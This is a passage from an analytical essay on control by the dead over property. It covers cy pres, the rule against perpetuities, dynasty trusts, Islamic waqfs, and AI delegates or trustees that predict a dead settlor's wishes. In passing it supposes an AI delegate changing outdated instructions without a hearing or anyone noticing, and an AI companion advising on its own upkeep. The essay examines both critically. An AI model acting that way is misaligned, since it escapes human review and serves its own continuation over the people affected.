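| What he would have said in 1861 | Perhaps to a newspaper demanding political rights for freed people |
| What he would have thought by 1867 | Unknown, since the war might have changed his priorities |

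Jackson had chosen these trustees, and six years after his death they could not agree on what he would have wanted. *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869) records that, even after the ruling, four of them thought the schools should get no more than $5,000. One of the four was Jackson's brother Edmund, who wrote in a letter that the court had no right to decide the matter. Another trustee, Samuel May, defended his own conduct in an article for the *Standard*, but Phillips refused to print it.

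The campaigners had a point, because Jackson's will called the United States "this infamous Union" and accused Massachusetts of conspiring with the slave states. He might well have preferred an angry newspaper to a school. The court described his purpose as moral education and the welfare of Black Americans, which favored schools. If it had described the purpose as political agitation on their behalf, which fits the will at least as well, the newspaper would have had a strong claim.

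### As near as possible

The court did not ask which use of the money would do the most good. It applied cy pres, a doctrine whose name comes from an old French phrase for "as near as possible". As the opinion explains it, the doctrine works like this:

1. The gift was charitable, and lawful when the donor died.
2. The donor had a general charitable aim and did not restrict the gift to one institution or method.
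3. Changed circumstances have since made the instructions impracticable or illegal.
4. The court then applies the money as near to those instructions as it can.

If trustees can still follow the instructions, the judges may not change them just because they have a better idea.

A related power, equitable deviation, lets a court change how trustees carry out a purpose without changing the purpose itself. In an earlier Massachusetts case, which the Jackson opinion describes, a donor had set up a fund to award prizes for discoveries about heat and light and had specified how the money should be invested. The court let the trustees invest it differently, which is deviation. It also let them spend surplus income on books, lectures and experiments in the same field, which is closer to cy pres.

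Trustees have traditionally needed a court's permission to make either change. An AI delegate that reinterprets an outdated instruction makes the same kind of change without a hearing, and perhaps without anybody noticing.

### Why detailed instructions fail sooner

Two older English gifts, which the Massachusetts judges discussed at length, suggest that more precise instructions can backfire. In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 "to redeem poor slaves" and did not say where. In 1723 Thomas Betton left half the income from the rest of his estate to free British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, and he forbade any other use of it. By the mid-1830s neither fund could serve its original purpose. The English court spent Lady Mico's money on schools for people newly freed in the British colonies. It would not do the same with Betton's because he had named Turkey and Barbary. His money went instead to charity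 schools in England and Wales, which were further from his aim of freeing slaves than the colonial schools would have been.

The legal scholars Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Weisbord use the term "dead hand paradox" for the way a trust becomes less durable as its terms become more specific. David Horton gives some modern examples in his 2023 review of their article for Jotwell. In one, a settlor forbids the trustee to sell shares in a company that later collapses. In another, a settlor requires the trust to pay a relative a regular income. Years later the relative has an expensive illness, and the income disqualifies them from Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes.

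Courts are reluctant to change private trusts. Under the traditional American rule, all the beneficiaries must consent and the change must not defeat a material purpose of the settlor. Horton reports that lawmakers have begun to let some trustees avoid court by "decanting", which means moving the property into a new trust. *Time to Sever the Dead Hand* (Leslie, 2013) criticises cy pres for trying to carry out donors' intentions.

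The woman who pays for her disabled brother's care faces the same trade-off when she instructs a delegate. "Send his carer $2,000 a month" is clear until the carer retires. "See that my brother is looked after" could apply for the rest of his life, but the delegate would have to decide what looking after him means.

### How well software predicts living people

A delegate may have far more evidence to work from than Jackson's trustees did, including decades of its principal's messages and purchases. If it could use them to predict her choices accurately, she could give it broad instructions and trust it to fill in the details. Researchers have tested such predictions on living people, with mixed results.

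Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built AI "twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the twins and the people new questions in 19 studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. On a scale where 1 means every answer matched exactly, the twins scored 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, and a model that knew only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and income, scored 0.746. By this measure, the hundreds of other answers added almost nothing. They helped a little more in telling people apart, but the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' was only about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

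Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The latest version of the study gives this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, and has it predict answers that it hasn't seen. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, to show how consistent they were with themselves. For the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the results were:

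| How the answer was predicted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The full simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency, which is impressive. A more famous figure from the study's original version, 85%, is easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that it means 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. On that scale, the new simulation reaches 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would already reach 75%.

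The simulations did much worse at the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share, entrust to others or keep. Their predictions were no closer to people's real choices than guessing the average choice for everyone. This matters because a delegate's work is mostly spending money.

The two studies differ partly because Park and colleagues' questions were closer to what the participants had already discussed. In their interviews, participants had stated the answer outright for about one question in ten, and had given some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material, and a dead principal's delegate will also face questions that nobody thought to ask the principal. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, adds that a low average error can be misleading, because a model can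 achieve it by keeping its predictions close to what is typical.

### Predicting what patients want

Medical ethicists have argued about such predictions for longer, because substituted judgment depends on them. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to help relatives work out what a patient would have chosen. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, and the model would predict an unconscious patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on material by or about the individual patient.

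The first working predictor appeared in the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Its models, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people, predicted whether someone would want resuscitation after their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all of them did better than the participants' own partners. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

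These scores are not high, but relatives do about as badly. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that the people who decide for patients predicted the patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If the patient's messages show what she wanted, her family should read the messages. If they don't, the model fills the gap with what is common among other people and may present it in her voice. This is slightly too simple, because evidence can support a conclusion that nobody wrote down. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being a full-time student, and the model can infer that he probably has no boss. But it is easier to infer a fact about someone's life than what she would have sacrificed to live another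 year, and Marchegiani is right that readers can't tell from a fluent answer whether it is based on the patient's own messages or on what is common among other people.

### Why the dead are harder

All these tests depend on a living person who can supply the right answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) accepts that nobody can check a prediction about a patient who never recovers, and suggests testing predictors on competent people with hypothetical scenarios. That could show how well a delegate predicts what people would say today about a museum that wants their boat, but not what they would think if they had lived decades longer.

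The nearest test is in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which used people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. But the test covers only a few years, and the participants were alive throughout. Even living people's preferences can change unpredictably, as they do for roughly 30% of patients according to a review of research on end-of-life care cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

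Mistakes about the dead also go uncorrected. A delegate that misjudges a living principal can learn from it when she sees the bill and complains. But if the sailor's delegate gives his boat to the museum, he can't object, even if he would have hated the idea. The gift then becomes part of the record, and a later model may treat it as evidence that he liked museums.

Even perfect predictions would leave moral questions open. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. But the factual question has several versions, and choosing between them is also a moral decision. In *Up close and personal*, Biller-Andorno (2021) describes how her group, while planning a resuscitation predictor, had trouble deciding what it should predict. The candidates included the instruction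 in the patient's file, the one the patient would have wanted, and the one that would probably be best for the patient.

What a dead principal would have wanted can depend on whether the delegate imagines asking him just before he died or after he had lived to the present. Suppose a man died in 1965 after telling his trustees to pay nothing to any grandchild who married someone of another race. If they had asked him on his deathbed about a particular fiancée, he would have said no. If he had lived until 2025, he might well have changed his mind, as a great many Americans did. A delegate can't learn from his letters which answer to follow. Somebody has to decide whether respecting him means keeping to the views he held or crediting him with views he never reached. Dworkin required an actual past decision, so he would presumably give the imagined 2025 answer no authority.

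To credit him with better views, a delegate would have to guess how his opinion would have changed if he had lived through those sixty years. It would have to base that guess on what other people came to think, so it would tend to find that the dead agree with the living. The grandchild would get the money, which seems right, but the decision would have very little to do with the man's wishes.

### Human trustees guess too

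Earp and colleagues reply that some of these worries apply to every method. Nobody can confirm a human surrogate's guess either, so it makes more sense to compare the available methods than to demand certainty from one of them. The same reply works for the dead. A trustee in 2060 may never have met the settlor and may have only a twelve-page deed to go on. A delegate with thirty years of the settlor's messages would probably make a better guess at what she would have said at the time of her death.

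That is a good answer to anyone who would rule out delegates merely because their predictions are uncertain, but the case for human trustees never rested on their skill at prediction. Jackson's trustees disagreed openly, the attorney general took part, and the master gave reasons that anyone could dispute. A delegate that produces a single confident answer hides such disagreement. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer. The executor could therefore put the same question to several models in several wordings, and treat the dead person's view as unknown if the answers conflict.

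Marchegiani proposes retrieval instead, which would suit a dead principal's delegate well. The system would show the person's own statements, with their date and context, to living people, who would then decide. If the sailor once wrote that a boat in a museum is a dead boat, his niece could read the whole message and judge whether he meant it or was just annoyed about the ticket price.

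## How has the law limited control by the dead, and why are the limits being lifted?

Even if a delegate knew exactly what the sailor would have wanted, his niece could still ask how long she has to follow his wishes. For about three centuries, the common law limited control by the dead to roughly a hundred years. Since 1986, many American states have removed that limit for trusts, mostly because of a tax.

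### Entails and the Duke of Norfolk's Case

In 1285 the English Parliament let landowners create entails, under which land passed to each holder's descendants, generation after generation. Dukeminier and Krier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* explains that an entail was an endless series of life interests. Each holder could live on the land and farm it, but could not sell it outright or leave it to anyone else.

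Judges came to dislike entails, and by 1472 they had approved a way to break them, a sham lawsuit called the common recovery. The holder arranged for a friend to sue him for the land and lost on purpose. This made him the full owner and ended his descendants' rights. The families' lawyers then tried giving land to one generation for life and setting conditions on who would have it next. Judges developed rules that destroyed many of these conditional gifts, but a statute of 1536 made possible a new kind that escaped those rules.

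The courts therefore had to decide how far into the future such a gift could reach. In the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682), an earl whose eldest son was mentally incapable had given an estate to his second son. If the eldest died childless and the second inherited the earldom, the estate was to go to a younger brother. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, upheld the arrangement because the condition would be met or fail within the lifetime of people already alive. Judges took another century and a half to settle how long after such a lifetime a gift could still take effect.

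### How the rule works

Courts eventually adopted the rule against perpetuities, which requires an interest in property to vest, if at all, within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created. An interest vests when it is certain who will get the property and that person has no conditions left to meet.

Dukeminier and Krier trace this period to what the head of a family could know. He could judge his living relatives, and might have good reason to keep land away from a reckless son, but he knew nothing about people not yet born. Judges therefore let his decisions govern for the lifetimes of people he could have known, plus the time the next generation needed to grow up.

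Suppose a man leaves shares in trust. His daughter Ann receives the income for life, and when she dies the shares go to those of her children who reach 21.

1. The will takes effect when he dies, so that is when the interests are created.
2. Ann is alive then, so the limit can run from her death.
3. Even if she has a baby in the last year of her life, that child will turn 21 within 21 years of her death.
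4. The gift can't vest too late, so it is valid.

Now suppose the will says 25 instead of 21. Ann might have a baby after her father's death and die when the child is three. That child would turn 25 about 22 years after Ann's death, which is a year too late. The gift is therefore void from the start for all her children, even if Ann already has a son of 24 and never has another baby.

Courts applied this test even to absurd possibilities. They assumed a woman of 70 might have another child. If a gift depended on the death of a man's widow, they assumed he might later marry someone not yet born, even if he already had a wife.

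If the person whose life sets the limit is a newborn who lives to 80, the limit falls 101 years after the gift. Lawyers can more reliably make a trust last about a century by naming a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families and ending the trust 21 years after the last of them dies. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) describes this as a favourite idea of academics that practising lawyers probably don't use. English lawyers instead name the living descendants of Queen Victoria or another monarch.

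The woman who supports her disabled brother could easily satisfy the rule with a trust that pays for his care until he dies and then gives the remaining money to a cousin. She could not tell a trustee to support every disabled member of her family forever, because some of them might be born in 2300. Charitable trusts are exempt, although courts can redirect them through cy pres.

### From a principle to a number

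The Harvard law professor W. Barton Leach called the rule a "technicality-ridden legal nightmare" and campaigned for a reform known as wait-and-see, which Pennsylvania had adopted in 1947. Under this reform, a court looks at what actually happens. If all Ann's children are over four when she dies, they will all turn 25 in time, and the gift stands.

The American uniform statute of 1986 simplified this by using a fixed period. An interest is valid if it satisfies the old rule or actually vests within 90 years, and a court rewrites it if neither happens. England's Law Commission recommended 125 years because that was probably the longest period lawyers could already get by naming royal descendants. Parliament adopted that period in 2009.

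Dukeminier and Krier object that a 90-year limit is "a number and not a principle". Once the limit no longer depends on whom the donor could have known, there is no obvious reason to prefer 90 years to a longer period. Washington State chose 150 years for trusts, Florida 360 and Wyoming 1,000. A Florida law professor told Dukeminier and Krier of a rumour that the state's legislators had multiplied 90 by four.

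### Should there be a limit at all?

The rule began as a way to ensure that land could be sold. If nobody knows who will own a field in 2150, nobody can sell full ownership of it today. This problem matters much less for a modern trust, because the trustee can usually sell whatever the trust owns and buy something else.

A better argument for a limit is that circumstances change. The legal historian Brian Simpson wrote that owners shouldn't tie up land for longer than they can reasonably foresee. But a perpetual trust can be flexible. In a typical one that Dukeminier and Krier describe, each generation can redirect its share among the founder's descendants and their spouses, or end the trust by handing the property over to them.

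The third argument is about fairness between generations. The law professor Lewis Simes held that if the present generation ties up all the capital, later ones will have nothing to leave except what they save from their own income. Thomas Jefferson thought that the earth belongs to the living, and Adam Smith attacked Scottish entails on similar grounds. Thomas Gallanis replies that some heirs are better off with a trust, such as people who can't manage money or are being pursued by creditors. That is true, but heirs may have no way to take property out of a trust that a great-great-grandfather set up. If they owned the property outright, they could still put it into a trust, though that might protect them less well from creditors.

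The main argument against limits is freedom of disposition, the idea that owners may leave their property as they like. Steven Horowitz and Robert Sitkoff call this the organising principle of American inheritance law in an article extracted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Some libertarians go further, arguing that a right to use up one's property while alive implies a right to control it for ever. That seems a large step, since a person who spends her money does not also decide what her descendants may do with theirs.

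Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, think this debate has concentrated too much on how long the dead may control property and too little on how they do it. They distinguish several kinds of control:

| What the dead person controls | An example |
|---|---|
| How people use the property | "Keep the house as a family home" |
| How the trustee invests it | "Never sell the brewery shares" |
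| How much each person gets | "Pay each grandchild $2,000 a month" |
| Who is eligible | "Choose among my descendants" |

Each kind of control does different harm, but the rule applies the same time limit to all of them. An order never to sell shares in a failing brewery could ruin a family in five years, while a power to choose among descendants might do no harm for a century.

Waggoner (2010), in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control*, reports that the American Law Institute declared the movement towards perpetual trusts ill advised in 2010 and proposed a rule that would essentially stop conditional gifts from continuing for people born more than two generations after the donor. Shepard (2012), in *Which the Deader Hand*, replied that the law now deals with most of the old problems in other ways, and compared the rule to using a medieval barber's amputation saw instead of a surgeon's scalpel. Shepard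 is right about keeping property on the market, but fairness between generations is harder to protect with narrower remedies. If the complaint is that someone who died two centuries ago is still deciding, the problem is how long that person's control lasts.

Most academics side with the Institute, but twenty-one states allowed perpetual trusts. Crawford (2012), in *Who Is Afraid Of Perpetual Trusts?*, suggests that very few law professors would defend such trusts.

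### A tax with a loophole

The federal estate tax, which dates from 1916, applies to property that a person passes on at death. A life interest ends at death, so its holder has nothing to pass on. A rich man could leave money in trust to pay income to his daughter for life and then to her children for life. After his own estate was taxed, no more estate tax would be due on the money until his great-grandchildren died.

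In 1986 Congress tried to stop this with the generation-skipping transfer tax, which applies as each generation's interest ends. But it let each person exempt $1 million (now $15 million) and set no limit on how long the exemption could last. Money placed in a trust under the exemption escapes these taxes for as long as state law lets the trust continue. By comparison, a fortune taxed in full at three successive deaths, at the 2005 top rate of 47%, would shrink to about 15% of its original size, ignoring growth.

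Before 1986 only Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin allowed perpetual trusts. Delaware followed and was open about doing so to stay competitive. New Jersey's legislators wanted local banks to be able to sell the same "dynasty trusts" as banks elsewhere. In 2002 Nevada's voters chose to keep their constitution's ban on perpetuities.

Horowitz and Sitkoff, in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, count nine state constitutions that ban perpetuities, including five in states whose statutes allow perpetual trusts. They argue that the bans prohibit these trusts, because a perpetual trust has the same purpose and function as an entail.

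### Did people want control for ever?

Lawyers and bankers in New York had complained for years that clients were taking their trusts to other states, but nobody had measured this until Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the annual reports that banks and trust companies file with federal regulators. They compared how trust assets changed over the same years in states that repealed the rule and states that kept it, adjusting for other changes in state law and the economy.

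Through 2003, repeal increased a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%, and its average account by about $200,000. Since 17 states had repealed the rule by then, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated that roughly $100 billion had moved, about a tenth of all reported trust assets. The estimate leaves out trusts run by relatives, who don't file reports. Repeal brought no increase in states that taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere. The states that attracted trusts therefore gained little direct tax revenue, but their banks and lawyers gained business and had good reason to lobby for repeal.

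These results could mean that people wanted to save tax or to control their descendants. To separate the two, *Perpetuities or Tax* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2005) looked at the years before 1986, when three states offered perpetual trusts but the new tax didn't exist. If many people wanted control for ever, those states should have attracted more than their share of trust money, but the paper found no evidence that they did. The test covers only three states and uses weaker data than the later study, but it is the best evidence available on the question.

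It suggests that few wealthy people wanted perpetual control enough to set up a trust in another state to get it. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes some exceptions, who arrange for a company to freeze their bodies and leave money in trust for their own return. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suspect that some demand would survive if Congress abolished the tax, because lawyers now have standard forms for perpetual trusts and clients have learned about their other benefits.

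People may use AI delegates that extend their control after death without intending to. Families who wanted to save tax created trusts that could bind their descendants for centuries, whether or not they cared about control. Similarly, someone who only wants her bills paid may set up a delegate that outlasts her, and she doesn't need to hire a lawyer to do it.

South Dakota, which has no state income tax, shows how big the trust business has become. Trusts there held about $680 billion at the end of 2023, up from $590 billion a year earlier, according to the public broadcaster SDPB (2024). That is roughly $740,000 per resident, so most of the money must come from elsewhere. Not all of it is in perpetual trusts. The South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026) counts 114 trust companies, of which 69 are public and 45 are private companies that typically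 serve a single family. In 2025 the state had 22 examiners to inspect them.

### Would an AI trustee bring the danger back?

Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, argues that states have abandoned the rule against perpetuities just as AI makes it necessary again. The reformers did not anticipate that a system built from a dead person's data could go on controlling that person's property and heirs. Catanzaro foresees inalienable property, extreme concentration of wealth and a "techno-feudal Necrocracy", and wants lawmakers to reconsider the repeals.

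Estate lawyers are already discussing how to build such a trustee. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) describes an AI system trained on the settlor's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. Software can't currently be a trustee under the law, but Murphy suggests making a company the trustee and requiring its human manager to follow the system's directions. In a milder version, the system only advises a human trustee.

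Lloyd Brown, a legal scholar at Swansea University, rejects the idea of an AI trustee because a trustee's duties require judgment and discretion. He would confine AI to operational tasks. But according to *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, the American uniform act on trust investment already lets human trustees delegate investment work to an "agent", without defining the term, provided they choose the agent carefully and monitor it.

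Catanzaro's prediction that property will become inalienable is the least convincing part of the argument. An AI trustee can sell shares as easily as a human trustee unless the settlor forbids it, and settlors have long been able to do that in a deed.

The more serious danger is that AI could stop the dead hand from weakening with age. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*. When it began losing money after his death, the trustees and courts had to work out what he would have wanted. Murphy presents this as a problem that a trained system could solve by giving an answer consistent with Pulitzer's values. But gaps in old instructions also let living people decide. If a trust deed says "choose among my descendants", a living trustee can respond to a granddaughter's illness or a grandson's plans. If a system that imitates the settlor makes the choice instead,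 he has in effect kept it for himself. He may not get what he wanted, since the AI simulations that Park and colleagues tested predicted people's choices about money no better than an average did.

Judges stopped a father's control at people he couldn't know, and appointing an AI trustee wouldn't let him know his great-grandchildren. A defender of AI trustees could argue from this history that the rule is unnecessary when the trustee could have detailed information about them. But the trustee's decisions would still rest on a guess about what he would have thought of them, and Simes's objection about fairness would apply even if the guess were correct.

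Restoring the old rule against perpetuities would help, but less than Catanzaro hopes. It would eventually end a private trust run by AI, though possibly only after a century, by which time three or four generations would have lived under it. The rule limits when interests vest but doesn't control who makes decisions in the meantime. It would also do little about a company that owns property outright and takes orders from an AI system, because companies can last indefinitely and no heir would have an interest yet to vest.

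Recent changes in trust law make the problem worse. According to Family Wealth Report, states including South Dakota and Delaware let settlors keep trusts secret from their beneficiaries for ever. People can't complain about an AI trustee's decisions if they have never heard of the trust. Requiring trustees to tell them would address this more directly than restoring the rule.

Tax law may discourage some uses of AI to control trusts. Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control this way could bring the trust back into his taxable estate, which would defeat the main purpose of creating a perpetual trust.

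### Trusts that look after a machine

A trust could also exist to maintain an AI system. Traditionally a private trust needed identifiable beneficiaries, but American law now allows trusts for pets and various other purposes. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) thinks the law "most likely" also allows a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. Crawford argues that the old requirement mattered because it gave somebody the right to sue a dishonest trustee, and proposes stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on the money such trusts can hold.

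Whether a trust that has a purpose but no beneficiary can last for ever depends on the state. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many states have adopted, suggests a limit of 21 years for most such trusts, but states can change or drop it.

Suppose a widow leaves $300,000 to keep her AI companion running. A trust for her dog would end when the dog died, but the companion has no natural lifespan. If running it continuously costs a dollar an hour and the money earns 4% a year, the trust could keep it running indefinitely. A cap on the money would have to be very low to prevent that, so Crawford's time limit would work better. The widow could name a friend to check on the trustee, but the friend will eventually die too. If the trustee then asks the companion how to spend the money, the companion will be advising on its own upkeep.

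## What happened to Islamic endowments bound to their founders' instructions?

Most American perpetual trusts date from after 1986, so nobody has seen how one fares when its instructions are three centuries old. Islamic law has a much longer record with the waqf, an endowment that permanently dedicates property to its founder's stated purpose. Muslims have founded waqfs since about 750, and some operated for hundreds of years under a single deed.

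### How a waqf worked

In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, the economist Timur Kuran (2001) describes how these endowments traditionally worked. The owner of a row of shops, for example, could declare that their rent would support a school in perpetuity. A deed recorded the property, the purpose and the rules for spending. A manager, or mutawalli, collected the rent, hired the staff and had to follow the deed exactly. A local judge enforced the deed and could dismiss a manager who stole. Other endowments supported the poor of a town or the founder's own children.

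Founders of waqfs used sham lawsuits to make their instructions permanent, according to Kuran (2013) in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*. The founder sued to change the deed, intending to lose, and the court's refusal became a precedent against anyone who tried later. English landholders also lost sham lawsuits on purpose, but they did so to break entails.

Owners had worldly reasons to give up their property like this. Rulers often confiscated private wealth, but people regarded a waqf's property as sacred, so a ruler who seized it looked impious. A waqf usually paid little or no tax. Islamic law reserves at least two-thirds of an estate for relatives, mostly in fixed shares, and a waqf let the founder avoid those shares. A father could favour one child, keep a farm in one piece or provide for a freed slave. A founder could also appoint himself the first manager,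 on a good salary.

Piety also helps explain why waqfs had no end date. Hoexter writes in *The Idea of Charity* that Muslims believed a charitable act earned its giver a reward in the next life, and that the reward lasted as long as the good deed continued on earth. On that belief, dead founders benefited from each further year that their instructions were followed.

### What waqfs owned and paid for

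Waqfs built and ran most of the region's great mosques, along with schools, hospitals, fountains and inns. By the end of the eighteenth century, their kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day in a city of about 700,000. Other waqfs paid for guild picnics, rare roses and the care of storks.

Estimates of how much land waqfs held vary widely. According to figures Kuran cites, they held half the farmland in Algeria in the mid-nineteenth century and a third in Tunisia in 1883. An estimate that they held three-quarters of the land in Turkey around 1800 is less reliable because it comes from adding up officials' opinions and reports. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024), in *Keeping while Giving*, put the share at a quarter to a third of all real estate in many parts of the Middle East at that time.

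Among Ottoman waqfs registered in the eighteenth century, 7% served only the founder's family, 75% served both the family and outsiders, and 18% were purely charitable. The size of the mixed group makes many waqfs seem more generous than they were. Adıgüzel and Kuran studied deeds registered in Istanbul between 1453 and 1923, excluding those of sultans and other top officials, and found that founders used their waqfs mainly to shelter wealth and pay for prayers for themselves and their relatives. Few of these waqfs helped the poor.

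### The inn on the abandoned road

Kuran argues that this system suited a slow-changing economy and later held the region back:

1. Founders could choose almost any lawful purpose, so thousands of them tried different things without a central plan.
2. Once a waqf existed, however, its mission and its methods had to stay as the deed described them. Kuran calls this "static perpetuity".
3. The manager was the founder's agent. If the deed was silent about an expense, the manager had to presume that the founder would have refused it.
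4. While the economy changed slowly, strict rules cost little and made it harder for managers to steal.
5. When trade and technology began to change quickly, the rules kept a great deal of property in uses that no longer made sense.

He imagines a rich waqf that supports a caravanserai, an inn for travelling merchants and their animals. Two centuries later the trade routes move and the inn stands idle. Because the deed names that building, the manager can't spend the money on a port, or even on another caravanserai along the new route, unless the founder foresaw the change. The founder presumably wanted to help merchants, and there are still merchants the money could help.

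Real managers faced smaller versions of this problem. Hürrem, the wife of Sultan Suleyman the Magnificent, founded a soup kitchen in Jerusalem in 1552 and endowed it with 26 villages. In 1789 some of its staff wanted to hire a money changer because they were handling more cash. The manager decided against it because the deed didn't provide for one.

Shatzmiller's *Islamic Institutions and Property Rights* examines rulings from North Africa and Muslim Spain, where managers wrote to jurists for advice about property endowed generations earlier. In fifteenth-century Fez, a man offered to build two grain silos at his own expense in a dilapidated endowed house, which would have raised its rent. The jurist forbade any improvement without "the express permission of the person who made the endowment".

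### Lawful ways to adapt

The law offered some relief, because every waqf had the poor, or some equally permanent charity, as its final beneficiary. If the caravanserai became useless, the income meant for merchants would eventually go to something like a soup kitchen. Unlike cy pres, this rule did not look for a purpose close to the original one.

A founder could also write flexibility into the deed. IslamicMarkets' *The Ten Conditions of Waqf* lists powers that founders could reserve, including the power to change the waqf's purpose. Many founders let managers sell or exchange property. But according to Kuran, the standard Ottoman wording allowed only one set of changes unless the deed said otherwise. After a manager made them, the new terms were fixed.

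Where the deed gave no such power, much depended on the judge. When the congregation of a seventeenth-century mosque emigrated, a Palestinian jurist found "room for disagreement" about moving its endowment to another mosque, which in practice permitted the move. Shatzmiller finds that the Hanafi school of law, common further east, made such changes easier than the Maliki school of North Africa and Spain. Still, one Maliki jurist advised a manager to sell an endowed saw before it broke and buy a share of a house or shop with the money.

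Some founders endowed money instead of buildings. These cash waqfs lent at interest, which offended strict jurists, but by the sixteenth century they made up more than half of new Ottoman waqfs. Money is easier to shift from one trade to another than a building is, but founders still restricted how managers could lend it. One eighteenth-century deed required loans at exactly 10%, and only to merchants based in the town of Amasya. When market rates rose above the rates in the deeds, some managers in Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs and re-lent the money at a profit. Only about a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century.

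### What rule-breaking cost

Managers also made changes without permission. Islamic law limited leases of waqf buildings to one year, which gave tenants little reason to repair them. Managers therefore signed long leases that periodically lapsed for a few days. Tenants began to look after the buildings, but their descendants came to treat them as their own, and some waqfs lost the buildings.

Vague wording made it easier to divert money. Hürrem's deed provided for the poor, but also for righteous believers who lived near Jerusalem's holy places, and almost any Muslim in the city could claim to be one. By the eighteenth century, some of the richest families drew income from her soup kitchen, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto its payroll.

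Kuran thinks this did lasting damage, because when a manager has to break the law to fix a roof, people learn that breaking the law is normal. As evidence, he compares corruption scores from 2000, when Western Europe averaged 7.7 and five Middle Eastern and North African countries averaged 4.3 on a scale where 10 is the cleanest. This evidence is weak because those countries differ in many other ways.

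His claim that evasion made confiscation easier is more convincing. A waqf's sacredness protected it only while people believed in its good works. In 1630 Koçi Bey, an adviser at the Ottoman palace, urged the state to take over most waqfs, arguing that they were really devices for keeping family fortunes together.

### Were waqfs really so rigid?

Many historians think this picture relies too much on the rules. Moumtaz (2021), in *Calling All Waqf Haters*, says that scholars have debunked the old view of the waqf as an obstacle to the market, and quotes the historian Randi Deguilhem as saying that waqf properties "often changed hands". Hoexter argues that exchanges and very long leases let endowments stay permanent while meeting economic needs, although the law allowed them only in exceptional cases. Rulers also redirected the largest endowments. In Algiers, the government decided how much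 of the income meant for the poor of Mecca and Medina reached them.

Kuran replies that court records show the changes people made but omit those they never attempted because a lawsuit would have cost too much. This is a fair point, but it makes his argument hard to test. The rulings Shatzmiller studied help because they include refusals. However, they come from the stricter Maliki school, and managers with no problems had no reason to write to a jurist.

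The larger claim, that static perpetuity helped to make the Middle East poor, is much less certain. Malik, in *Is Middle East's Economic Descent a Legal or Political Failure?*, objects that nobody can trace the effect of Islamic law without asking how rulers enforced it and what they wanted. Kuran's own history partly supports this objection. Owners founded waqfs largely because rulers might seize their property, and that danger could have discouraged investment even if every deed had been flexible. The rulings from Fez still show that old instructions blocked sensible changes, whatever effect those instructions had on the region's wealth.

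### How governments took over

Egypt nationalised waqf land in 1812, but people there kept founding new waqfs. From 1839 the Ottoman government put the empire's waqfs under a ministry, which pooled their income and spent some of it on palaces, parades, streetcars and foreign debt. New city governments, starting with Istanbul's in 1856, took over services such as water supply and street cleaning.

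European powers went further in some of their colonies, taking control of waqf property and income from founders and managers, and dismantling the system in Algeria and Tunisia (Deguilhem, *Colonial States Claiming Waqf*). In Turkey, a 1935 law replaced private trustees with state officials (Middle East Forum, *Did State Absorption of Religious Endowment Catalyze Political Islam?*). Egypt abolished the family waqf in 1952 (Samad, 2013), and its land reform gave trustees government bonds in exchange for waqf land (Cizakca, *Cash Waqfs in Egypt*).

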